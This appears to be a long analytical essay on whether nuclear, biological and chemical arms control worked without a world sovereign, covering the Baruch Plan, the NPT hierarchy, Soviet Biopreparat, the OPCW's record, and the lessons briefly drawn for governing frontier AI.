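The arms control treaties were bargains between two states, either of which could withdraw. Most other countries instead promised never to build nuclear weapons, let inspectors check, and risked sanctions if they cheated. If that counts as government, the third premise of the argument from nuclear peace, that no sovereign supplied the restraint, is partly false.

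A state can often get its way without being sovereign. A sovereign has final authority, so nobody can veto or overturn its rulings. It has compulsory jurisdiction, so its rules bind even those who never agreed to them and want to leave. It also has superior force, enough to make any subject obey. A mugger, for example, has superior force but no jurisdiction. The International Court of Justice gives final rulings, but only on states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no police. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* refers to "some measure of" coercive, centralised global authority, which allows for an order that is only partly a government.

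### The Baruch Plan

The great powers have only once seriously negotiated over giving an international body ownership of the means to make the bomb. In March 1946, a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a plan for the State Department. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that the consultants thought inspections would not be enough. They wanted a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a weapon. The agency would spread its plants among several countries so that no single country would be left with all of them if the scheme collapsed.

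Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the American proposal, made it harsher. In his speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators and said no great power should be able to veto the punishment. The Spectator (1946) observed that every state would have to surrender sovereign rights to the proposed authority.

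The authority Baruch proposed would have had the final say on atomic matters and compulsory jurisdiction over anyone who handled uranium. But he left the penalties for later negotiation and did not propose giving the authority an army, so even this plan relied on national armies for superior force. Zaidi and Dafoe think the quarrel over the veto was probably pointless, because the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war. In 1946 that would have meant war with the United States, the only country with atomic bombs.

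The order of the steps was also a problem. The plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies, and that Washington wanted it to give up both before deciding whether to continue. The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order, requiring all atomic bombs to be destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The first step each side proposed would have left the other exposed. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood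 as a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more than enough causes. Stalin was committed to building a bomb. Many American officials wanted to keep their monopoly and expected it to last for years. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked like a mortal threat to Moscow. Better diplomacy probably would not have helped, though they speculate that an agreement might have been possible if Stalin had died in 1945 or if the two powers had been equally strong.

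They acknowledge that their evidence is better for the American side. But the Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* support the same conclusion, since Stalin and his foreign minister did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Russell was right to call an international atomic authority Utopian.

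### Two classes of state

The superpowers later agreed on a system that put no one above them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These are the countries that had tested a bomb before 1967, so no other country can qualify. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

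The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material in the non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). If it finds a violation, its board can report the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions that every UN member must apply. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto sanctions, including those against itself, and these are the same five countries that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons.

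The Council has sometimes used these powers much as a government would. It ordered Iraq to disarm under inspection after the 1991 Gulf War, and it later imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran. Resolution 1540, passed in 2004, went further by requiring every state, including those that had never joined the NPT, to make laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. Pakistan, which had not joined the NPT, was on the Council and objected to its legislating for the world, but voted in favour.

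Resolution 1540 is the clearest case of compulsory jurisdiction in the nuclear order, but it doesn't require any state to give up weapons and sets no penalty for ignoring it. It mainly strengthens governments' control over people on their own territory. Such control would help with a danger like Bostrom's "easy nukes", but it does little to prevent war between states.

### What it took to make states join

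Many countries had no wish for the bomb and lost little by signing the NPT. Others had dangerous neighbours. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, explains how a cartel of nuclear powers could bring in both. Suppose that two rival states are each deciding whether to build a bomb. A state gains z if it has the bomb and its rival does not, loses z if the reverse is true, and pays c to build one. If z is greater than c, each will want to build a bomb, although both would be better off if neither did. The cartel can offer a reward a for joining the treaty and threaten a penalty d for staying out. Leaving aside the problem of cheating, a state will join if

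a + d ≥ z − c

Suppose c is 3 and the world has 100 states. Ninety are in mild rivalries, where z is 5, and ten are in bitter ones, where z is 10. The mild rivals need an inducement of 2 and the bitter ones need 7. If the cartel used only rewards and offered every state the same terms, it would have to give all 100 states 7 each, or 700 in total. A treaty worth 2 to every state, with private deals worth another 5 to each of the ten bitter rivals, would require only 250. Some states may need too large a reward even in a private deal, and the cartel leaves them out and punishes them.

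The penalty d makes this cartel more like a government than a club, because the cartel could deny outsiders nuclear fuel and technology, while a club leaves them no worse off than before. Verdier notes that the treaty at first let countries that had not signed it buy nuclear material under looser inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had an effective monopoly on nuclear fuel until 1977, closed this loophole by demanding the same inspections from everyone. The main exporters also coordinated their rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, set up in 1975. A country that had never agreed to the inspections could still refuse them, but it would have to give up the supplies.

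The most valuable private deal was extended deterrence, a promise to retaliate on behalf of an ally. About thirty countries now rely on the United States for this. The exchange is quite close to the one Hobbes described, in which subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them. West Germany stayed non-nuclear under this protection. When South Korea arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium, the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction and promised to keep its troops in the country. South Korea gave up the purchase, and American pressure had a similar result in Taiwan.

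But American protection was never as certain as Hobbes would have wanted. France built its own bomb partly because Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would risk New York to defend Paris. The United States could also withdraw its protection. On Hobbes's own account, a subject who can reasonably doubt the sovereign's protection has a reason to keep a weapon.

### Collusion between enemies

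In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that the United States and the Soviet Union jointly enforced the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons while competing over almost everything else. Some scholars describe the NPT as a grand bargain that most states accepted willingly, and others as a cartel that the superpowers forced on them. Coe and Vaynman's model combines the two views. The superpowers could coerce only a few holdouts, so they needed most countries to comply willingly. Those countries were more willing to comply if they expected the superpowers to stop the holdouts. Sweden's prime minister told the Americans in 1963 that his country's choice would depend on whether West Germany got the bomb.

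Each superpower also needed the other's help, because otherwise one could exploit the other's restraint. According to Coe and Vaynman, both superpowers had seen advantages in letting some of their clients have the bomb, but changed their minds after France and China became nuclear powers and much less obedient allies. Coe and Vaynman also examined how the superpowers reacted when countries failed to join the treaty or broke its rules, and found support for the model. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, although earlier studies had not found this.

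In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti, one of four reviewers, accepts that the superpowers colluded but disagrees about why. He thinks they needed to stabilise Europe once each could destroy the other, and that Moscow's main worry was always West Germany. One Soviet diplomat said that the treaty was "directed against the FRG" (West Germany) and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. Moscow did not criticise India's 1974 nuclear test. If Nuti is right, the apparent government was largely a settlement of the German question that other countries were asked to sign.

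Gavin (2015) argues in *Strategies of Inhibition* that the United States has led efforts since 1945 to slow, stop or reverse the spread of nuclear weapons among friends and enemies alike, using treaties, alliances, sanctions and sometimes force. He thinks it did so to protect itself from nuclear attack and keep its freedom of action. A 1992 planning document, quoted in American Affairs, warned that nuclear proliferation "if unchecked by superpower action" could tempt Germany and Japan to arm.

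Washington acted from self-interest, but its role still resembled government, since plenty of kings also kept order for their own benefit. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, raises a better objection. If alliances, sanctions, civilian nuclear aid and American missiles on allied soil all count as efforts against proliferation, it is hard to say what does not. The theory is easiest to test in cases where stopping the spread of the bomb conflicted with other American aims, and the record in those cases is mixed. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan over their nuclear programmes even though it needed both as allies. But after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

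### Where the authority stopped

Nobody governed the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They decide for themselves which of their civilian plants the IAEA may inspect, and their promise to negotiate towards disarmament has no deadline or penalty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT and built nuclear weapons. The United States settled for an understanding that Israel would neither test a bomb nor announce that it had one. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at American urging, exempted India from its ban on nuclear sales to countries without full inspections.

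North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then announced in 2003 that it was leaving. The treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if the member itself decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council has punished it with sanctions ever since, so leaving the treaty did not put it beyond the Council's reach. But it has kept its weapons, which make disarming it by force very dangerous.

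The dispute over Iran shows what happens when the five permanent members of the Security Council disagree. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany used a procedure from an earlier nuclear agreement to restore UN sanctions on Iran. Russia and China said the move had no legal force, and no court could settle the matter for all of them.

The same dispute dominated the NPT's review conference in the spring of 2026, where members met to assess the treaty and agree on further steps. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the American delegation insisted that the final document include a statement that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. After four weeks the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided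 not to put the document forward. It was the third failure in a row, after the United States blocked agreement in 2015 and Russia did in 2022. Viet called this "disastrous for this regime".

"Disastrous" may be too strong, because a review conference cannot inspect or punish anyone, and the treaty's obligations stay in force when a conference fails. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that all three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue and thinks they should not focus on such issues. But six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The failure also counts against the idea that a nuclear directorate rules everyone else, since the United States could not get Iran, a non-nuclear state it had recently bombed, to accept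 a sentence of text.

The table scores the order on each mark of a sovereign.

| Mark | Five recognised powers | Four other nuclear states | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final authority | None, since each has a veto | Security Council rulings, if no veto protects them | Security Council rulings, if the five agree |
| Compulsory jurisdiction | Almost none | Export controls, Resolution 1540 and sanctions on North Korea | Inspections, with a right to leave the treaty |
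| Superior force | None | Weak, since they can retaliate | Usually overwhelming, but in the hands of individual states |

### Anarchy at the top, hierarchy below

These scores suggest that the nuclear order had two levels, with anarchy among the strongest states and a good deal of hierarchy over the rest. The political scientist William Walker described something similar in *Nuclear Order and Disorder* (2000), where a managed system of deterrence kept the nuclear powers from fighting and a managed system of abstinence kept most other countries from arming. The two systems depended on each other, because countries without the bomb accepted going without it partly in return for protection and a promise of eventual disarmament.

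Nick Ritchie argues in *A Hegemonic Nuclear Order* (2019) that the nuclear powers maintain their position through institutions and ideas as well as force, so that their own arsenals seem responsible and other countries' ambitions seem dangerous. Many non-nuclear states have rejected this distinction, and in 2017 they negotiated a treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined it. The treaty supports Ritchie's claim that the order is unequal, but it also suggests that the nuclear powers have not persuaded everyone that their privileges are legitimate.

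Waltz would not call any of this government, because he thought strong states had always told weak ones what to do and that this was compatible with anarchy. Diskaya explains in *Kenneth Waltz's Thermonuclear Dilemma* that Waltz credited the change in world politics after 1945 to nuclear deterrence and to there being only two great powers. On this reading, the third premise is true. Waltz's view fits the exemptions for Israel, India and Pakistan, which look more like favours between states than like law. It fits less well with Resolution 1540 or the inspections, which apply general rules to countries that no state treats as an enemy.

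The two-level reading seems the most accurate, and it divides the third premise into two claims. The great powers avoided war with each other without a sovereign, so the long peace remains a counterexample to the Leviathan argument. But the limited spread of the bomb is a much worse example of restraint under anarchy, because powerful states imposed some of that restraint on weaker ones.

The limited spread of nuclear weapons may also help explain the peace among nuclear states. Some analysts once predicted 25 or more nuclear states, which would have made at least 300 pairs that could miscalculate. Today's nine make 36. If enforcement prevented much of that spread, the peace depended partly on a hierarchy that kept other states from getting the weapons. Waltz would answer that a slow spread might have done no harm, and many countries would have stayed non-nuclear anyway. Nobody can say how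 many of the additional pairs enforcement prevented.

The hierarchy also depended on the states at the top. Bell (2023) attributes the success of American non-proliferation policy partly to American military and economic power and to domestic agreement about using it. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, published in January 2026, warns that rivalry among the United States, Russia and China is eroding the cooperation that supported the system. A world state, by contrast, could not lose its authority over nuclear weapons just because its three strongest provinces became rivals, unless it was already close to civil war.

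### Whether the top level needs a ruler

Other theorists doubt that anarchy among the nuclear powers can last. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Bounding Power* (2007) that nuclear weapons have made anarchy too dangerous, but that a world state might become a tyranny with no outside power to oppose it. He proposes an arrangement in which states bind each other through strong arms control institutions and no single body holds all the force. His model is the United States before the Civil War, when the American states had a common government but kept their own militias.

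The historian Campbell Craig thinks Deudney's scheme does not go far enough. His *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* defends a "Weberian" world state, one with a monopoly on the legitimate use of force, which is how the sociologist Max Weber defined a state. The scheme's obvious weakness is that members who kept the means to rearm might do so in a crisis, and Deudney's own example ended in a civil war between the states. But a world state strong enough to prevent this could also become the tyranny Deudney fears.

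Craig's position is compatible with the third premise, because he agrees that the nuclear powers had no ruler. He disputes the second premise, about luck, since he has to deny that their peace is reliable. Yet he told E-International Relations that Khrushchev's acceptance of what nuclear weapons meant was one of the most important events of the twentieth century. Khrushchev had realised that a war that killed everyone could not bring about world communism. He answered to no higher authority, so his restraint supports the argument Craig rejects, though only for leaders who draw the same conclusion.

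Deudney's view leaves more of the argument intact. If he is right, states can control a catastrophic technology without a world state, but they will need much stronger mutual restraints than the nuclear powers have accepted so far.

The political scientist Alexander Wendt argues in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) that people and states struggle for recognition as equals, and that as war becomes more destructive this struggle will push them towards a common authority, probably within one or two centuries. Countries in his world state could keep their armies if a binding procedure decided when to use them. On this view the IAEA and Resolution 1540 might be early pieces of a world state, and eighty years of peace without one would prove little. But Wendt's long timetable makes the theory hard to test. The nuclear trend does not clearly support it either, since the great powers negotiated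 over international ownership in 1946 and have never seriously done so again.

The two-level reading is less encouraging for AI than for the bomb. The nuclear hierarchy mostly restrained latecomers, but the states most likely to build superintelligence first would be at the top, where the nuclear order had no ruler. Zaidi and Dafoe add that more nuclear weapons bring little advantage once a state has a secure second-strike capability, whereas they see no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. Two leading AI powers could therefore agree to hold everyone else back and still race each other.

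## The biological and chemical weapons bans

The bans on biological and chemical weapons apply equally to every member, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States, Russia and China have all accepted them. In this respect the bans are a better test of whether the strongest states can restrain themselves without a world state than the nuclear order is. Large-scale use of either kind of weapon has been rare since 1945, but several governments secretly broke the rules and most of them went unpunished.

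### Gas and germs up to 1945

Germany began large-scale gas warfare in April 1915, when its troops released chlorine at Ypres in Belgium. The other main belligerents soon used gas too, and it killed roughly 90,000 soldiers, about 1 per cent of the war's military dead. In 1925 governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Grunden and Tuovinen, 2025) describes it as little more than a promise not to use these weapons first. Countries could still make and store them, nobody was responsible for checking compliance, and the promise lapsed if the enemy used gas.

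Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia ten years later. Japan, which had signed the protocol but not ratified it, used chemical weapons more than 2,000 times in China. It also spread diseases there and elsewhere in Asia, causing casualties estimated at tens to hundreds of thousands, most of them civilians. Shiro Ishii, the army doctor behind the germ programme, had read the Japanese delegation's report on the protocol and concluded from the ban that such weapons must be worth having. His Unit 731 killed an estimated 3,000 prisoners at its main research centre. After the war the United States gave Ishii and his colleagues immunity in return for their data. To keep the deal secret, it did not prosecute anyone for Japan's gas attacks either.

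Germany murdered huge numbers of people with gas in its death camps, but the armies fighting in Europe hardly used it on the battlefield. They were ready to. The budget of the American Chemical Warfare Service rose from $2 million in 1940 to over $1 billion in 1942, and Britain planned to drop cattle feed laced with anthrax on Germany if Germany used biological weapons first.

### Why the armies held back

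The weapons' low military value may partly explain the restraint, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since Italy and Japan found gas worth using. Gas drifts with the wind, and soldiers wearing masks can fight through it. Germs are even harder to use, because a disease takes days to disable anyone and the agents are fragile. In British trials at sea after the war, sunlight cut the half-life of some airborne agents from minutes to seconds.

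Ethiopia and China could not retaliate with gas, which suggests that fear of retaliation protected the countries that could. Grunden and Tuovinen think this fear, or practical difficulties, probably restrained Hitler more than any personal horror of gas, which had injured him as a corporal. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but one of its leading chemists warned Hitler that the Allies might have them too. Fear of retaliation is a weaker explanation for why American forces did not use gas on the Pacific islands in 1945, when Japan could do little in return.

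In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argues that the effects of gas on people do not fully explain the revulsion against it. States banned gas shells in 1899, before anyone had used them, and later users of gas felt obliged to explain themselves. Germany pointed out that its chlorine at Ypres had come from cylinders, while the ban covered only projectiles. The Pacific war supports Price to some extent. The United States firebombed Tokyo and dropped atomic bombs on two cities but did not use gas, although its army considered using it in an invasion of Japan. Its reluctance was evidently about gas in particular, not about killing civilians. Price also thinks that governments broke the taboo more easily against people they regarded as uncivilised, as Italy did in Ethiopia. Such people were usually also the least able to retaliate, so it is hard to separate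 the two explanations.

*Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), by the political scientist Jeffrey Legro, compares gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities. Governments had tried to restrict all three before the war, but only the restraint on gas lasted. Legro attributes this to military culture, meaning each service's settled beliefs about how to fight. The German navy had prepared its submarines to raid shipping and the British air force believed in bombing, so both pushed for these attacks. No leading army in Europe had built its plans around gas, and officers tended to regard it as a nuisance.

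This comparison is useful because the same governments were fighting the same war in all three cases. But officers may have disliked gas partly because it was disreputable, in which case Legro's explanation depends on Price's. Neither the officers' dislike of gas nor its bad reputation guarantees restraint in an emergency. In 1940 Churchill's government prepared to use mustard gas against German troops if they landed on British beaches, even if Germany had not used it first.

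### The Soviet programme

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969. Three years later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature. The convention prohibits developing, making or keeping these weapons, and was the first treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapon. It has no inspectors, but a state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

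Davis (1999) writes in *Nuclear blindness* that Soviet leaders regarded the convention as a worthless piece of paper because they could not believe the Americans would be foolish enough to give up such weapons. In 1973 and 1974 they set up an organisation, later known as Biopreparat, that hid weapons work inside a civilian biotechnology industry. Civilian work never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any of its 52 sites. Davis estimates that Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people at its height, and that the defence ministry's own laboratories employed perhaps another 15,000. Grunden and Tuovinen give a similar total of up to 60,000. At least nine sites could each make hundreds of tons of agents such as plague, anthrax and smallpox. By 1985 the Soviet Union had long-range missiles available to carry plague.

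In 1979 a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, someone had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the machines ran for several hours. Soviet reports listed 96 cases and 66 deaths, while Grunden and Tuovinen give 68 known deaths. The true number may be higher, because the KGB reportedly destroyed most hospital records. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat and refused to let Western observers investigate. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the anthrax had come from a military facility, and an American and Russian team confirmed that the victims had inhaled it.

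Even after Sverdlovsk, Western governments did not grasp how large the Soviet programme was. Davis describes a senior British official dismissing the biological threat as "nebulous" in 1979. Western governments learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected. British and American experts first visited the programme's sites in January 1991. The convention had been in force for nearly sixteen years before outsiders saw the sites of its largest known violation.

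Iraq ran a smaller programme. It said it had 25 missiles ready with biological warheads at the end of 1990. It did not fire them in the Gulf War that followed.

### Destroying the chemical stocks

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is much stronger than the Biological Weapons Convention. Its members must declare their chemical weapons, destroy them and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which began work in The Hague in 1997. The convention has 193 members. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt and North Korea have done neither.

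Members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, according to a student guide from the World Federation of United Nations Associations, the *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000, so the two strongest military powers gave up more than nine-tenths of the total. They took longer than promised. Uzumcu (2024), a former head of the OPCW, recalls that the final deadline was 2012 and that there was no legal basis for extending it. After fierce debates, the members let the major possessors continue past the deadline in return for more openness. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks in July 2023, which the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023) calls a great success.

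The Chemical Weapons Convention was a great success, and no world state imposed it on the United States or Russia. Inspectors watched rival states destroy their entire chemical arsenals, which has never happened with nuclear weapons. Fear that inspections would expose military secrets held up nuclear treaties, but it was a smaller obstacle here because visiting a disposal plant reveals little that would help an enemy attack.

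Finding stocks that a government has not declared is much harder. The OPCW carried out 200 inspections of chemical plants in 39 countries in 2025, but these were mostly checks on civilian industry. Members can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory. None did so in the convention's first 25 years, even when publicly accusing each other of cheating.

### What happened to the violators

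The table lists the best-known chemical attacks since the 1980s. Syria's government under Bashar al-Assad denied its attacks, and Russia denies responsibility for the poisonings and for using chemical weapons in Ukraine.

| Attack | Reported deaths | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq on the Kurdish town of Halabja, 1988 | 3,200 to 5,000 | No UN sanctions at the time. Iraq hanged the official in charge in 2010, after the American invasion |
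| Syria on Ghouta, 2013 | About 1,400 | Under threat of American attack, Syria joined the convention and gave up its declared stocks |
| Syria on Khan Shaykhun, 2017 | At least 80 | American missile strikes |
| Syria on Douma, 2018 | 43 | American, British and French strikes |
| Nerve agent in Salisbury, England, 2018 | 1 | Expulsions of Russian diplomats, and sanctions |
| Poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, 2024 | 1 | Sanctions |
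| Gas on the battlefield in Ukraine, since 2022 | At least 3, according to the Dutch government | Sanctions |

Iraq used gas against Iranian troops for years before Halabja. The Security Council condemned the attacks but imposed no penalty, and the United States kept helping Iraq because it did not want Iran to win.

Syria shows how a government can join the convention, accept inspectors and still keep some of its weapons. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) notes that Assad kept using chemical weapons after the OPCW had verified that the declared stocks were destroyed. In May 2026, after Assad had lost power, inspectors found a hidden cache with the new government's help. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that it included rockets of the type used to attack Ghouta with sarin, a nerve agent.

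Identifying who carried out a chemical attack can take almost as long as finding the weapons. In January 2026 the OPCW's investigators concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a gas cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. They could investigate who was responsible only because the OPCW's members had voted in 2018 to allow it in Syria. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) explains that doing the same in any other country would require a separate decision. In Ukraine the organisation has confirmed the presence of CS, a tear gas that police may use but that is banned as a method of warfare, but has not said who used it. It has no authority to act on its own initiative over alleged chemical attacks in Sudan.

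Even punishments already in place do not always last. In June 2025 the United States removed 266 employees of Syria's main chemical weapons centre from its sanctions list without explanation, according to *Why Did the United States Lift Sanctions on Assad's Chemical Weapons Scientists?* (Koblentz, Earnhardt and Keep, 2026).

### How much the bans prove

States may have given up biological and chemical weapons because they did not value them much. The United States and the Soviet Union could still destroy each other with nuclear weapons, so chemical weapons added little to their security. Davis disputes part of this, since the American biological programme could produce 650 tons of agent a month in 1969 and had made usable weapons. But a state can readily give up an effective weapon if it does not need it. Egypt and Syria, which faced a nuclear-armed Israel without nuclear weapons of their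 own, were much less willing to give up their chemical ones. If states give up only the weapons they can do without, the bans are weak evidence about whether they would give up a technology that might decide who dominates the world.

The Soviet programme counts more strongly against the argument from nuclear peace. The Soviet Union violated a treaty it had helped to write, on an enormous scale, partly because its leaders assumed the other side was cheating. Its rivals found out mainly because an insider told them. The deaths at Sverdlovsk also show that restraint in war does not protect people from accidents during weapons development.

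When governments gave way under pressure, the pressure often came from a stronger state. Syria, for example, joined the Chemical Weapons Convention because it feared an American attack. Such coercion resembles the nuclear hierarchy more than restraint among equals.

Norms arguably limited the use of these weapons even where governments broke the treaties. The Soviet Union built the largest biological arsenal in history and is not known to have used it in war. In Ukraine, Russia has used nothing comparable to the nerve agents it once stockpiled, even when its army was retreating. After Ghouta, Assad's forces relied mostly on chlorine, which kills far fewer people than sarin and is easier to explain away, though they used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun. Chemical attacks probably caused less than 1 per cent of the roughly half a million deaths in the Syrian war.

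The denials are also evidence of a norm, in the same way as Eisenhower's complaints about the nuclear taboo. If these governments had thought of gas as just another weapon, they would have had less reason to lie about it.

This reply has some force, but it does not show whether the norm or fear caused the restraint. Assad had reason to expect American missiles after another mass killing, and Iraq in 1991 had reason to fear nuclear retaliation. The Soviet plague missiles were meant for attacks on enemy cities in a great-power war. No such war happened, so their non-use is a consequence of the long peace and is not separate evidence for restraint. Plague and smallpox could also have spread back to Soviet cities.

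The bans support the narrower claim that states can limit the use of a terrible weapon without a world state, especially when they have other ways to fight. They are much weaker evidence that states can trust a rival's promise not to develop such a weapon in secret.

### The two conventions in 2026

According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025), the Biological Weapons Convention has 189 members, and the unit's authorised staff grew from three people to four after a decision in 2022. The OPCW, which oversees the chemical weapons ban, has about 500 staff. Members of the biological convention are supposed to report each year on their laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks, but the most that have done so for any one year is 113 or slightly more. The first formal complaint to the Security Council under the convention came in 2022, when Russia accused the United States over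 laboratories in Ukraine. The Council voted down Russia's proposal for an investigation.

In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that inspections would expose military and commercial secrets without catching cheats. The subject stayed off the agenda for 21 years, until members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. By August 2026 its negotiators had agreed, at least provisionally, on 93.5 per cent of their draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They had five working days left, in December, to agree on the rest. The Italian diplomat Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the conference that created the group, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing.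 The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over how far states may restrict exports of biological materials and technology. Even if members agreed on the full report, it would not create inspectors, because its passages on verification deal with what future discussions should cover.

The chemical convention has inspectors, but they depend on governments for money and access. By March 2026, they had resolved only 7 of the 26 known gaps in Syria's declarations, and more than 100 sites might still have needed a visit. That January, they went to a Syrian military base to examine 75 undeclared cylinders. Syrian officials told them that someone had taken the cylinders away on Christmas Eve and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports later progress,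 with inspectors verifying the destruction of 42 undeclared bombs in August.

Britain and four other European governments concluded in February 2026 that Navalny had died of epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. The OPCW's director-general replied that using any toxic chemical to kill people violates the convention, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory. In July Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the poisonings, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

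The OPCW plans 210 industry inspections for 2026 but warned in March that worsening security and rising travel costs might prevent it from completing them. Some members were also late with their contributions. By October, according to Koblentz, the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

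## What states give up when they forgo nuclear weapons or frontier AI

Governments gave up biological and chemical weapons most readily when they had little need of them. Most countries also lost fairly little by forgoing nuclear weapons. A state without them can still run nuclear power stations and make isotopes for hospitals, and a strong ally may promise to protect it. States would lose more by forgoing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, because the model that could help plan a cyberattack is much the same as the one that writes software for a bank.

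### Four countries that gave up the bomb

Sweden planned to build 100 small nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) describes how Sweden designed its civilian power programme to also make plutonium for these weapons. It chose heavy-water reactors, which run on natural uranium, so that it would not need American fuel. At the end of the 1950s, the United States cut the price of enriched uranium for buyers who promised not to use it in weapons. That made light-water reactors, which need enriched fuel, the cheaper way to generate electricity, but it is harder to get bomb material from their spent fuel. By switching to them, Sweden saved money on electricity but gave up much of its ability to make plutonium for weapons.

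Sweden's army and navy also feared that a bomb would consume their budgets, and public support for one fell from 40 per cent in 1957 to 17 per cent in 1965. Military leaders had meanwhile come to believe that the American nuclear umbrella covered Sweden. A 1960 American policy paper envisaged helping Sweden against a Soviet attack, but Jonter finds no evidence that Washington told the Swedish government about this. Bergenäs, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), reports that some analysts suspect a deal. If Jonter is right, Sweden gave up the bomb partly because it expected American protection that Washington had never promised.

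South Korea had an explicit American guarantee, but its ruler, Park Chung Hee, doubted that it would last. Park authorised work towards a bomb in late 1974, according to a CIA report described in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. *Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers* recounts that in June 1975 he told the *Washington Post* South Korea would have to develop nuclear weapons if it lost the American nuclear umbrella.

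The United States had agreed to supply South Korea with power reactors and objected only to the French plutonium plant. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* warned that everyone would take such a plant for a weapons programme and that North Korea would ask its allies for a similar plant. Park ended the talks with France in January 1976 and suspended the weapons programme that December. South Korea kept its reactors and its alliance with the United States, and decades later it was building reactors for export.

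Kelley (2020) describes South Africa as the only country to have produced nuclear weapons and then given them up voluntarily. According to NTI, it had six finished bombs and part of a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction in February 1990. No ally offered protection in return. South Africa also saved little money, since the Institute for Science and International Security puts the programme's cost at a tiny fraction of the defence budget.

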